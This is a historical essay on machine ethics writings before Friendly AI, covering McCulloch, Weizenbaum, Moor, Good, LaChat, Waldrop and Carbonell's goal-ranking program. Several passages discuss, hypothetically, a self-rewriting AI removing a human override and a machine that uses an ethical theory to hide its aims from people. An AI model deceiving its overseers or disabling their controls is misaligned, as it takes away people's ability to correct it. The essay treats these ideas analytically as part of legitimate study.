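# Machine ethics writings before Friendly AI, 1987 to 2000

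## What machine ethics and Friendly AI mean

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave in ethically acceptable ways. The science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase in "A Question of Responsibility", in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 8 No. 1 (1987). James Gips (1991), in "Towards the Ethical Robot", asked which moral theories a programmer could build into a robot. Roger Clarke (1993), in "Asimov's Laws of Robotics", asked whether a short list of rules could keep a robot under reliable control. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", about machines that take moral considerations into account when they act.

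All four writings came out before Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which set out a plan for an AI that would stay benevolent however intelligent it became. Histories of AI safety, the effort to keep AI from doing serious harm, often start with Yudkowsky's circle and leave out the earlier authors. Specialists in machine ethics remember them better, and Anderson and Anderson included both Gips and Clarke in *Machine Ethics*, a later collection of essays. Historians of AI safety can fairly pass over the early authors if they were working on a different problem, but the usual history is incomplete if they independently reached much the same one. Which is true depends largely on what each side meant by an ethical machine and which machines they had in mind.

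### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

Computer ethics, the older and more familiar subject, is the study of how people ought to build and use computers. If a hospital's record system leaks patients' files, the fault lies with people, perhaps the engineer who left a security gap or the manager who ignored a warning about it. The remedies are also aimed at people, through professional codes, training and law.

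Suppose the same hospital installs a program to allocate intensive-care beds, and two patients arrive when only one bed is free. The program might favour the patient more likely to survive, the one with more years of life to gain, or the one who arrived first. Each of these is a moral position that reasonable people dispute, and the program will act on one of them whether or not anybody at the hospital has thought about the choice. Machine ethics is the study of which standard such a program should follow and how to express it in a form the program can apply.

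Gips made this distinction in 1991, separating the "traditional" topic of computers and ethics from the attempt to build ethical robots. Anderson and Anderson illustrate it with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one and is responsible for what it bumps into, whereas a robotic one moves around by itself. Supervising its every move would remove the benefit of having it, so any standards it is to follow must already be built in.

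Some systems are hard to place on either side of this line. A bank's cash machine raises moral questions (it must pay the right customer, limit the damage if it pays the wrong one, and keep the account private), but its designers can foresee nearly everything it will do and settle those questions in advance. The philosopher James Moor, whose scheme Anderson and Anderson summarise, calls such a device an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, works out the best action from a representation of ethical principles, much as a chess program works out a move. The bed program could be either: implicit if it only ever applies "first come, first served", because its designers have then done all the moral thinking, or explicit if it does some of that work itself by weighing survival against need case by case. The simpler version could as easily count as good engineering,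 and so as computer ethics. Clarke's article is also a borderline case, since much of its advice is for the people who design systems.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Writers on machine ethics in these years already had one famous proposal, which came from fiction. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. According to Clarke, Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell formulated the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940. The laws were first set out in print in the story "Runaround", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published in March 1942.

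1. First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being" and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. Second Law: a robot "must obey orders given it by human beings", but not "where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. Third Law: a robot "must protect its own existence", though only so far as doing so "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

The laws are ranked, so when two conflict, the robot follows the higher one. If someone orders a robot to push a man down the stairs, it refuses, because the First Law outranks the Second. If someone orders it into a furnace to fetch a spanner, it goes, because obedience outranks survival. A robot under attack may dodge or run, but it may not injure the attacker to defend itself. Clarke also draws the less obvious conclusions that nobody can use such a robot as an accomplice to murder and that it must generally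 let people dismantle it if they tell it to.

In the stories, engineers build the laws into the circuits of a robot's "positronic brain", so a robot cannot choose to break them. It can still misread them or find that they conflict, and Asimov admitted that this ambiguity gave him a steady supply of plots. The laws are therefore an odd basis for an engineering standard, but they did influence engineers. Clarke notes that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his lifelong interest in robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager. Clarke suspected that the laws also influenced working roboticists and programmers, if only subconsciously.

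Asimov's laws of robotics certainly shaped the writing on machine ethics. Waldrop wanted a theory in their spirit. Gips quotes them in full on the first page and immediately rejects them as "laws for slaves". J. Storrs Hall put the First Law at the head of *Ethics for Machines* (2000). By 2001 Yudkowsky was complaining that almost all existing discussion was framed in terms of "Asimov Laws" and restraining AIs, which Yudkowsky considered entirely the wrong way to think about the problem. Because nearly everyone had read Asimov, a shared debt to him is weak evidence that one of these authors had read another.

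### Singularitarians and Friendly AI

A singularitarian is someone who expects smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and works to bring it about or shape it. According to *Singularitarianism*, a page on the community website LessWrong, Mark Plus coined the word and Yudkowsky later narrowed it. It originally covered anyone who advocated the idea that a "singularity", a break in human history brought on by technology, was coming. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) required a person to want it and to act. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, did much to shape the expectation. Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Singularitarians differed widely over what would come next. Yudkowsky lists visions that range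 from an economic boom that ends hunger to a world in which every human lives on inside a computer. He also includes one in which superintelligent machines have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and break people up for spare atoms.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI designed to stay benevolent towards humans. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit then less than a year old, launched its founding document, *Creating Friendly AI*, on 15 June 2001. The proposal covers any AI that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including one that has rewritten itself until it is far more intelligent than its makers. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is weak or misinformed, and assumed, to be on the safe side, that nobody could contain such a system by force. He proposed building an AI that wants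 to be Friendly and would see an unfriendly change to its own goals as undesirable, because "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." *Creating Friendly AI* compares this AI to Gandhi, who was free to choose evil but had no motive to, because he cared about the people it would have hurt.

The name "Friendly AI" is a little older than the document. Yudkowsky circulated a draft for comment on 18 April 2001, under the heading *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and his message mentions an announcement the previous September that a paper with that title was under way. The name was therefore in use by September 2000. Allen, Varner and Zinser published that same year, and Waldrop, Gips and Clarke had published years earlier.

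Taken literally, the definitions make Friendly AI a branch of machine ethics, since in both cases the designer is trying to get the machine itself to behave well. But Friendly AI concerns a machine that is harder to control. The designer of the bed program could sensibly give it a rule for ranking patients and let a doctor overrule the result, because the program can't remove the doctor's override. An AI that can rewrite its own code could remove it, so the override protects people only as long as the AI has a reason to keep it. A badly designed bed program also harms patients in only one hospital until somebody switches it off, whereas Yudkowsky thought that failure with Friendly AI could destroy humanity's future. Someone writing in 1987 could therefore call for machines with good values built in without holding any of the singularitarian expectations, and we can't infer much from the words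 "machine ethics" on a title page about which of the two worries the author had.

### The AI these authors had in view

The best-known AI product of the late 1980s was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, typically as several hundred if-then rules, and applies it to cases such as a diagnosis or a loan. A "knowledge engineer" got the rules by interviewing the specialist. The magazine *Computers and People* (1987) reprinted the outline of a professional seminar on AI from that spring, which gives a fair picture of what the term covered. Expert systems and knowledge engineering each have a heading, with items on how a system can explain its reasoning, how long it takes to build and what tools would run on an IBM personal computer. Vision and robots share a single heading. The issue of *AI Magazine* that carried Waldrop's article has a similar mix, including a tool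 for querying programs in plain English, a report on the commercial exhibits at a conference, and accounts of research on expert systems and intelligent machines.

Expert systems gave advice, and a person usually decided whether to act on it, whereas robots acted directly. Gips opens by asking how "our mobile robots" ought to behave once they are "free-ranging", which was still some way off in 1991. Gips acknowledges this, and mentions that it is extremely difficult to write a program that predicts what an action will do in the world. Gips had heard of only one working computer system for ethical reasoning, and its builders presented it at the same workshop.

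Clarke, by contrast, thought robots had already arrived, but people had not recognised them because they did not look like robots. Clarke called the systems that ran chemical plants, air conditioning and automated warehouses "arguably robotic", and also saw robotic features in electronic payment and traffic control. Such systems acted directly on the world, and even ordinary data processing had become so embedded in organisations that junior staff could hardly question the decisions it produced. Clarke published this in the same year that Vinge forecast the end of the human era, which was a very different reason for worrying about computers.

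By the later 1990s the list also included software agents, programs that carry out errands over a network, such as searching or trading, while the user isn't watching. An agent could do harm without a body or great intelligence if it had some freedom to act and a bad rule for using it. None of these technologies required an author to imagine a machine that would redesign itself to be smarter than its makers, though an author still could.

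### The four writings and their dates

Gips's essay has two dates. He presented it in May 1991 at a workshop on "android epistemology" in Perdido Key, Florida, but the expanded version wasn't printed until 1995, in a book also called *Android Epistemology*. Clarke was in print before Gips. The workshop date is a better guide to when Gips had the idea, while the print date better reflects when most other people could have read it. Clarke, then in the Department of Commerce at the Australian National University, published in two successive issues of a magazine for computing professionals. A dash in the table means that no earlier presentation is known.

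| Author | Profession | Place of publication | First presented | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldrop | Science journalist | *AI Magazine* 8(1) | – | March 1987 |
| Gips | Computer scientist | *Android Epistemology* (MIT Press) | May 1991 | 1995 |
| Clarke | Computing academic | *IEEE Computer* 26(12) and 27(1) | – | December 1993 and January 1994 |
| Allen, Varner and Zinser | Authors at a philosophy department | *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* 12(3) | – | 2000 |

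## Ethical machines before 1987: McCulloch, Weizenbaum, Moor, Good and LaChat

Waldrop named machine ethics in a 1987 article, but the idea of a machine that behaves ethically was at least 35 years old by then. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in animals and machines), read a paper on ethical robots at a conference in New York in September 1952. Between 1976 and 1986, a computer scientist, a philosopher, a statistician and a theologian each addressed part of the subject.

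### McCulloch's ethical machine

In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, published in *Acta Biotheoretica* in 1956, McCulloch asked how a machine could come to follow the rules of a society without being told them. He used the smallest possible society, two players of a game such as chess.

The machine starts with a desire to play and a desire to win, and its opponent quits whenever the machine makes an illegal move. At first the machine moves almost at random. A failure disrupts the internal state that produced the move, but a success leaves it unchanged, and the machine remembers which moves led to which results. Since only legal play keeps the game going, the machine gradually learns the rules, using the same circuits and memory it would use to improve its play.

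McCulloch reserved the word "ethical" for this machine. He called a machine "moral" if a programmer puts the rules in beforehand, and compared it to someone whose religion comes from revelation or tradition. He called a machine "virtuous" if its wiring lets it play only by the rules. All three may play equally well. By these definitions, Asimov's robots are virtuous but not ethical, because the Three Laws are built into the circuits of their brains.

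McCulloch's ethical machine can also learn Go, checkers or any other game that its society plays, but it can never be certain that it has the rules right. After many games of chess it will conclude that nobody may move two pieces at once, and it will suffer "consternation" the first time its opponent castles. If an opponent cheats consistently, the machine will take the cheating for one of the rules. McCulloch joked about politicians here, but this is a serious problem for any plan to teach machines ethics by example. The machine learns what its companions do, including what they ought not to do, so it would fit into a corrupt society as well as a decent one. McCulloch thought science could not help answer questions of good and evil, and he offered only an account of how a machine could acquire values.

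### Weizenbaum and Moor on delegating decisions

By the 1970s programs were giving advice on real cases, and the argument moved to which decisions people should hand over to them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to this question through ELIZA, a conversation program he wrote in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what the user typed and turning them into questions. David M. Berry (2023) writes in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled to see people become emotionally involved with it. Some of his colleagues, according to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, instead predicted cheap automated therapy for everybody.

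In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not be given certain tasks even if they can perform them. His chief examples were the decisions of judges and psychiatrists. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

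John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, took the book to mean that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this and said he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. But he argued that because a computer would learn about the world differently from a human being, its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. He separately objected that machine psychotherapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He pointed out that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and said that what matters is what the patient loses in exchange.

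Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, disagreed in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that it is sometimes right to treat people as less than whole persons, as when an election treats voters as anonymous. He thought programs were dangerous mainly in the hands of poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them, and programmers can help by making the program show its reasoning. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the people Weizenbaum had doubts about. He had warned in 1972 that no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says", so there was nobody to argue with.

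The philosopher James Moor, who later distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents, answered Weizenbaum at greater length in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He first addressed the objection that computers only calculate and never decide anything. In a narrow sense, deciding is selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card. In a broad sense, it includes finding the options and weighing them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did all of this. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula with experience, until it beat a champion. Moor saw no need to require consciousness as well, since drivers in heavy traffic make many decisions while thinking about something else. He also thought a computer could make decisions even when people were using it to decide, since voters use a president to make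 decisions and the president still makes them.

Moor thought that how well computers make decisions was an empirical question, and that both enthusiasts and critics had claimed more than the evidence supported. The best evidence is the record of past decisions when a decision is clearly right or wrong, as in betting on a horse, but the reasons behind the decision matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor gives grades. MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, offered some evidence of both kinds. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable, and the system, which had over 200 rules, could explain how it had reached a conclusion.

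Moor could therefore reply that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its sick better than any of its members could. A computer judge could conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents or "a superb philosophical theory of justice", and nobody could know in advance that its grounds would be unacceptable. Moor has the stronger argument here, because Weizenbaum had written "always and necessarily" without showing it. But Moor's reply does not answer the objection about patients. If treatment by a machine makes people think of themselves as objects, it will do so even when the machine has excellent reasons for its advice.

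Moor did not want people to take a computer's competence on trust either. A company might announce that its computer had decided on a 20% layoff when the computer had merely listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority. And even a competent computer might not be the right one to decide. Moor tried out three general prohibitions and found a counterexample to each:

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** People might want to keep certain medical decisions that a computer would make far better, and the cost would be lives.
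- **Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently.** Some factory work and long space flights are so dull or dangerous that it could be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from them.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Suppose computers drive much more safely than people, and the accident rate soars whenever people take over. It might then be better to make taking over impossible.

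Moor settled on a single prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by these, including whether to use a computer, and have no further standard for judging a change in the values themselves. A computer that began to promote the welfare of computers to the detriment of people would no longer serve human ends. People also remain responsible, and must keep asking how competent the computer is and why it should decide in their place.

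Moor thought this prohibition would rule out very little, since people rarely change their basic values. But questions about priorities among values arise all the time. A program that allocates intensive-care beds has to rank survival against years of life, even if everyone at the hospital agrees that both matter. To respect Moor's prohibition, a person must settle that ranking before the program runs, in enough detail to cover the patients who will arrive.

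### Good and the machine that works out ethics

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed giving some of this work to the machine. He was already known for a 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine," which he defined as one that surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Singularitarians later built on this argument, so Good is a forerunner of both Friendly AI and machine ethics.

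In "Ethical machines" (1982), Good held that obedience is not enough, because an obedient machine is only as ethical as whoever gives the orders. He divided the problem into defining ethics and building a machine that follows the definition. For a statistician, the natural starting point was expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best action is the one with the highest total. Suppose two patients need the same bed, which would give one an 80% chance of ten more years and the other a 50% chance of twenty. If every year has the same value, the totals are 8 and 10, so the second patient gets the bed.

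The sum is easy, but relying on it raises at least four problems. A year may be worth more to one patient than to the other, and there is no agreed way to compare them. It is unclear whose welfare to count, since the total could include the patients' children or somebody who will need the bed tomorrow. It is also unclear whether a year of life two decades away should count as much as next year. Finally, adding up may itself be unfair, because a hospital that always chose the higher total would regularly turn away old people.

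Good proposed letting the machine learn from cases. People would supply examples of conduct they call ethical, and the machine would infer theories that fit the examples and work out what those theories imply. One advantage is that people often agree about a case when they can't agree on a theory. Good also had a more concrete version, in which a computer infers the implicit utilities of medical consultants from their decisions. These decisions imply how bad a consultant considers a painful condition compared with death, which the consultant may be unable to say directly.

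For example, an operation might either cure the condition or kill the patient, with a cure valued at 1 and death at 0. If the consultant operates whenever the chance of success is above 90%, and otherwise leaves the patient alone, then the two choices must be worth the same to the consultant at exactly 90%. The operation is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the consultant implicitly values life with the condition at 0.9.

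This only works if the computer knows what the consultant believed about the risks. A consultant who refuses to operate at 95% may think the condition quite bearable, or may distrust the surgeon's figures. The decisions also have to be consistent. McCulloch had reported that male rats deprived of food and sex preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. No set of utilities fits that pattern, since food would have to be worth more than itself. McCulloch calculated that a nervous system of six cells could produce such circular preferences. Even when utilities do fit the decisions, they reflect what consultants value, which may not be what their patients value or what anyone should value. McCulloch's machine had the same problem when its opponent cheated.

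Good nevertheless thought that an ultraintelligent machine should be able to work out ethics in this way, and called this "one reason for not fearing it". Such a machine plausibly could, because a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities would surpass them at moral philosophy too. But knowing what is ethical does not by itself make a machine act on it. A successful swindler understands very well what other people consider honest. A machine with an excellent theory of ethics and a quite different goal could use the theory to predict what people would object to, and then hide it from them.

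Good divided the problem into defining ethics and building a machine that follows the definition. Working out ethics solves only the first part. The reassurance still has some value, because an ultraintelligent machine would be unlikely to do harm out of moral ignorance, and it would know how to act ethically if its builders got it to care about doing so.

### LaChat on experiments that create a person

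Michael LaChat, who taught at a Methodist seminary in Ohio, was more concerned about what people might do to the machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, published in the summer 1986 issue of *AI Magazine*, he complained that even researchers who raised ethical questions looked at AI's effects on society and not at the AI as the subject of an experiment. He added that philosophers and theologians had been silent on AI, "with a few exceptions". LaChat cited Weizenbaum but not McCulloch, Moor or Good.

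LaChat had in mind a "personal" AI, one that could converse well enough to count as a person. He would accept as evidence the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Trying to build such a machine would be an experiment on a person. Since the Nazi atrocities, medical codes had put the protection of the subject well ahead of any benefit to society, and they were especially strict about nontherapeutic research, which does not benefit the subject. LaChat placed the AI project in that category because its subject does not exist until the experiment succeeds, so there is no sick patient to treat.

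LaChat saw two differences between creating such an AI and having a child, which one could call an experiment of the same sort. Long experience of human birth has taught people how to care for a fetus, whereas AI researchers would have almost no experience to guide them. And the species needs children to survive, while AI is "more a luxury than a necessity". He concluded that trying to create a self-aware, communicating AI was "prima facie immoral", or wrong unless some weightier consideration could justify it.

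LaChat left room for an exception if the builders could guarantee the conditions of a sound birth, and he went through the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to see what that might involve. The ban on slavery seems to forbid the purpose of robotics. Building a robot for a single task looks like engineering a baby without arms so that it will become a great soccer player. The right to freedom of movement may require legs. It is also hard to see how anyone could give a machine the capacity for pain without causing it some. LaChat admitted that all this was "somewhat silly" for now, but he thought that consciousness might emerge unexpectedly from a sophisticated enough system, and that it would then be too late to start thinking about it.

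The comparison with medicine is weakest on the question of harm, which matters most. A patient harmed in a medical trial would have been better off without it, but an AI would never have existed without the experiment. LaChat saw this and said that the morality of the experiment depends on whether consciousness of any quality is better than none. If it is, giving an AI a limited life does not wrong it, and LaChat's argument applies only to lives so painful that it would be better not to have them.

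LaChat also asked whether such a machine could make moral decisions. He did not think free will was much of an obstacle, since nobody had settled whether humans have it. His standard was the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", a judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no stake in the outcome, is free of disturbing passions and can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels. An unemotional AI might do better than a human on all of these except the last. Empathy probably requires emotions, and perhaps even a similar body, though LaChat saw no reason in principle why engineers could not reproduce it.

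LaChat was less hopeful about ranked rules. Asimov's First Law requires a robot both to do no harm and to prevent it, and these duties conflict if the robot can save one person only by injuring another. The duty to prevent harm also has no obvious limit, and LaChat wondered whether every robot ought to leave for Pakistan, where it might do the most good. The laws also turn heroism into an obligation. People praise a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his comrades but don't blame one who doesn't, whereas Asimov's robot would have to jump. LaChat suspected that no hierarchy of principles could adequately account for moral choice, and that a self-aware AI might reject all programming and choose its own rules by trial and error, much as McCulloch's machine had learned chess.

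## Waldrop in 1987: machines carry values whether or not anyone intends it

Waldrop, a reporter for the journal *Science*, wrote about AI as an observer. "A Question of Responsibility" is an excerpt from *Man-Made Minds*, his book on the field, which Walker and Company published in 1987. AI Magazine printed the excerpt less than a year after LaChat's essay.

People still disagreed in 1987 about whether AI was possible. King reviewed Waldrop's book in *Artificial Intelligence* alongside a monograph on that dispute, and wondered whether products that used AI techniques should carry a warning that the science behind them might be impossible. Waldrop assumed that machines would keep getting more intelligent, but his argument for machine ethics does not depend on a machine nearly as capable as Good's.

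### From built-in values to machine ethics

The core of the argument takes up only a few sentences, which break down into five steps:

1. Intelligent machines will embody "values, assumptions, and purposes".
2. They will do so whether or not their programmers consciously intend it.
3. As machines become more intelligent, people will leave more decisions to them, so the built-in values will matter more.
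4. People should therefore think "carefully and explicitly" about what those values are.
5. Perhaps this calls for "a theory and practice of machine ethics", in the spirit of Asimov's Three Laws.

The wording of the third step is a reconstruction. Waldrop writes that careful thought becomes "imperative" as computers and robots grow more intelligent, and the likeliest reason is that people will hand more decisions to more capable machines. If everyone followed Weizenbaum's advice not to give machines any decision that demands wisdom, the values inside machines would matter much less. But the argument only requires that some decisions with moral stakes go to machines, or that people routinely follow the advice of programs like MYCIN.

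The second step, that values get into a machine even when nobody deliberately puts them there, is the most important, because otherwise a cautious programmer could build a neutral machine by leaving them out. Suppose a knowledge engineer is building an expert system for bank loans, and one of the rules an experienced loan officer provides is that an applicant who has moved house twice in three years is a poor risk. Neither of them means to take a position on who deserves credit, but the program will turn away people who move for seasonal work, however reliably they repay. It will also treat an unpaid loan as worse than refusing a good applicant.

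Even people who know the subject well can miss this. In *the male gaze*, a memoir chapter, a writer on AI admits to long imagining that AI would be free of bigotry because it ran on symbolic reasoning and algorithms. The writer came to think that algorithms "embody the unexamined assumptions of their programmers", a view very close to Waldrop's.

### Carbonell's goal hierarchies

Waldrop thought the work of Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, offered "a glimmer" of how computers might make ethical choices. Carbonell's program POLITICS read short accounts of international conflicts and interpreted them from the standpoint of a chosen ideology. An ideology in POLITICS consists mostly of goals, both one's own and those of the other countries involved, ranked by importance. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell 1979) shows the program interpreting a single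 sentence of news, that Congress was likely to approve the Panama Canal treaty.

The operator first loads the goals of a conservative American policy maker. The program then matches the sentence to a script, a stored outline of how a familiar kind of event unfolds, in this case a vote in a legislature. It infers that approval means a vote in favour, that the treaty's terms will then take effect, and that control of the canal will pass from the United States to Panama. Next it compares this outcome with the goals and finds two violations, since American military strength and the ability to deter Soviet aggression will both fall. When the operator asks whether the United States should approve the treaty, the program answers no. Asked further questions, it gives its reasons: Russia wants to control the world, the Panamanian leader Torrijos is a communist who will let Russia in, and Congress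 should therefore vote against the treaty.

To model a liberal, Carbonell kept the same reasoning process and changed the goals. In this version, the United States and the Soviet Union both want world peace above all, and humanitarian goals matter more than a strong defence. Working through the treaty by hand with these goals gives a different result. Panama still gets the canal and American military strength still falls, but that loss counts for less. A Soviet Union that wants peace has no motive to seize the canal, so the reasoning about a takeover never starts. If the program's data also include the fact that the treaty would settle a dispute with Panama, approving it serves the highest goal, world peace.

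| | Conservative goals | Liberal goals |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States mainly wants | To contain communism, with a strong defence as the means | World peace |
| What the Soviet Union mainly wants | World domination | World peace |
| Immediate effect of the treaty | Panama controls the canal | Panama controls the canal |
| What follows from that | Russia tries to take over | A quarrel with Panama ends |
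| Advice to Congress | Reject (Carbonell's printed run) | Approve (worked out by hand) |

Only part of this disagreement is about values. The conservative reading rejects the treaty largely because of the belief that the Soviet Union wants to dominate the world, which is a belief about another country, not a value. A program with the liberal ranking and the conservative's picture of Russia might well reject the treaty too, because a Russian takeover of the canal would endanger peace. Waldrop therefore had good reason to list assumptions alongside values.

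The example also helps explain how values can enter a program unnoticed. The operator of POLITICS picks an ideology by name. Suppose instead the programmer had written only one set of goals and never thought of it as an ideology. The program would still report that the treaty was bad for the United States, and a reader could easily take this for a neutral finding.

Waldrop suggested that a hierarchy of goals could embody ethical concepts in much the same way. If avoiding the loss of human life, whatever the person's nationality, were placed above the treaty program's other goals, the program would first look for ways the treaty might cost or save lives. It would turn to military strength only if it found no difference. But the same ethical goal could lead to opposite advice, because the program would still have to predict the deaths. With the conservative's picture of Russia, it might predict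 a takeover followed by a war, and advise Congress to reject the treaty. With the liberal's picture, it might predict more danger from the anger that a rejection would cause in Panama, and advise Congress to approve it.

A ranking of goals also does not specify which means are acceptable. POLITICS chose its actions from about forty strategies for dealing with opponents. Many are ruthless, because Carbonell was modelling how people behave in conflicts rather than how they should. One strategy is to threaten something the opponent values more than the goal in dispute, with a "trick option" in which the threat is a pretence. Carbonell illustrates the method with a guard trying to stop a prisoner from escaping. The guard first tries to work out the prisoner's plan and block something it depends on, for instance by keeping the keys out of reach. If he cannot guess the plan, he points a gun at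 the prisoner and tells him he will die if he moves.

The guard might also have two goals that outrank preventing the escape: nobody should die, and, ranked below that, nobody should deceive anyone. The guard can still keep the keys out of reach. But a sincere threat to shoot conflicts with the first goal and a bluff conflicts with the second, so a guard who cannot guess the plan may have to let the prisoner try. That seems right if the prisoner is a forger. If he is likely to kill somebody after escaping, it depends on whether the first goal covers deaths the guard merely fails to prevent, which is the difficulty LaChat had found in Asimov's First Law.

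Another problem with ranking goals is that it doesn't show how much more one matters than another. If a hospital's program ranks saving lives strictly above relieving pain, it will spend the entire budget on a treatment that saves one patient in a million before it buys any painkillers. Good's expected utilities avoid this by putting a number on each outcome, but somebody has to supply the numbers. Carbonell did include some measure of the drawbacks of pursuing a goal, so that a guard could give up on stopping the prisoner when they became too great. An ethical version would need a similar allowance, and deciding how large to make it is again a moral question.

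Waldrop thought the hard part would be "formulating precisely what those concepts ought to be", and it has remained hard. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed attempts to program ethical behaviour and found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain, or on which technique best implements a given theory. There was also no settled way to check the results. Nallur suggested that implementing ethics for one domain at a time might be a useful intermediate step.

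Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson defend a similar approach in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They derive a principle for the machine from cases in a single domain where applied ethicists are clear about the right action. Where people disagree, they would not let machines act on their own. This makes the hard part smaller and more manageable, but it would keep machines away from many of the decisions that made Waldrop's question urgent, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed.

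### What it means for a machine to have values

"Embody" can mean three things here. The first is that a thing has values built into it, as nearly every tool does, because its maker decided what it would be good for. A speed bump, for example, embodies a preference for safety over speed. The second is that a machine represents its values. POLITICS does this by storing its goals as data, so people can read them, replace them and see how the advice changes. The loan program has values built in but does not represent them, since none of its rules covers how bad it is to refuse a good applicant. The third is that a machine might hold values, meaning that its goals are really its own and people could fairly praise or blame it for acting on them.

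In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers how close a chess computer comes to holding values. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, has skeletal versions of beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks these fall somewhat short of the guilty mind that criminal law requires, but finds it hard to say what is missing if one looks only at the chessboard. Deep Blue cannot consider cheating and has no other way to misbehave, so there is nothing to blame it for. Dennett is readier to give it credit, and says it is the best candidate for who beat Kasparov.

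Waldrop's argument does not depend on the answer to that question. Built-in values are enough to support the claim that machines embody values without anyone intending it, but the proposal to use goal hierarchies needs represented values, because nobody can put an ethical goal at the top of a ranking that the program does not contain. Neither the claim nor the proposal requires a machine to hold values or deserve blame.

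But built-in values alone do not obviously create a need for machine ethics. Speed bumps have built-in values too, and no one proposes a separate ethics for them. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to the "dubious inference" that if machines act in ethically relevant ways, then we need a machine ethics. Existing ethics of technology may be enough. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor had already defined computer ethics broadly enough to include analysis of the nature and social impact of computer technology. A bank that examined its loan rules for hidden unfairness would be following Waldrop's advice to think carefully and explicitly about built-in values, but it would be doing ordinary computer ethics.

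The objection works well for a device as predictable as a cash machine, but it is weaker for a program that has to deal with situations nobody listed in advance. POLITICS accepted stories that Carbonell had not written conclusions for, and worked out its verdict from the goals. For a program like that, thinking carefully about values includes deciding how to state them so that the program will apply them sensibly to a new case, and computer ethics had little to offer on that. The last step of Waldrop's argument therefore follows for programs that face new situations, but not for predictable devices. He probably had such programs in mind, since he was writing about machines that become "more and more intelligent".

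*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also warns that weaker versions of machine ethics risk reducing "having an ethics" to something that would not normally count as having one, for instance because it involves no reflection. The warning applies to POLITICS, which never considers whether its highest goal is worth pursuing. This is not a serious problem for Waldrop's argument, because in the quoted steps he concludes only that people need to work out the machine's values, not that the machine is a moral being.

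### Whether designers stay responsible

Another objection is that talk of machines' values excuses the people behind them from responsibility. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues along these lines that worrying about machines for which nobody can be responsible distracts from the more urgent job of developing machines for which humans can be responsible. That job includes dividing tasks well between people and machines, and assigning clear responsibilities to the people who operate the machines.

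The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, however, distinguishes two meanings of "responsible". Liability-responsibility concerns who caused a harm and who must pay for it, while capacity-responsibility concerns whether someone can understand what the relevant norms require, reason about it and control their conduct accordingly. If the intensive-care program gives the bed to the wrong patient, the hospital may be liable, and the program plainly lacks the capacity to understand what it did. But the program still needed a standard for ranking patients. Waldrop could accept that responsibility stays entirely with people, and add that it includes choosing the program's values well.

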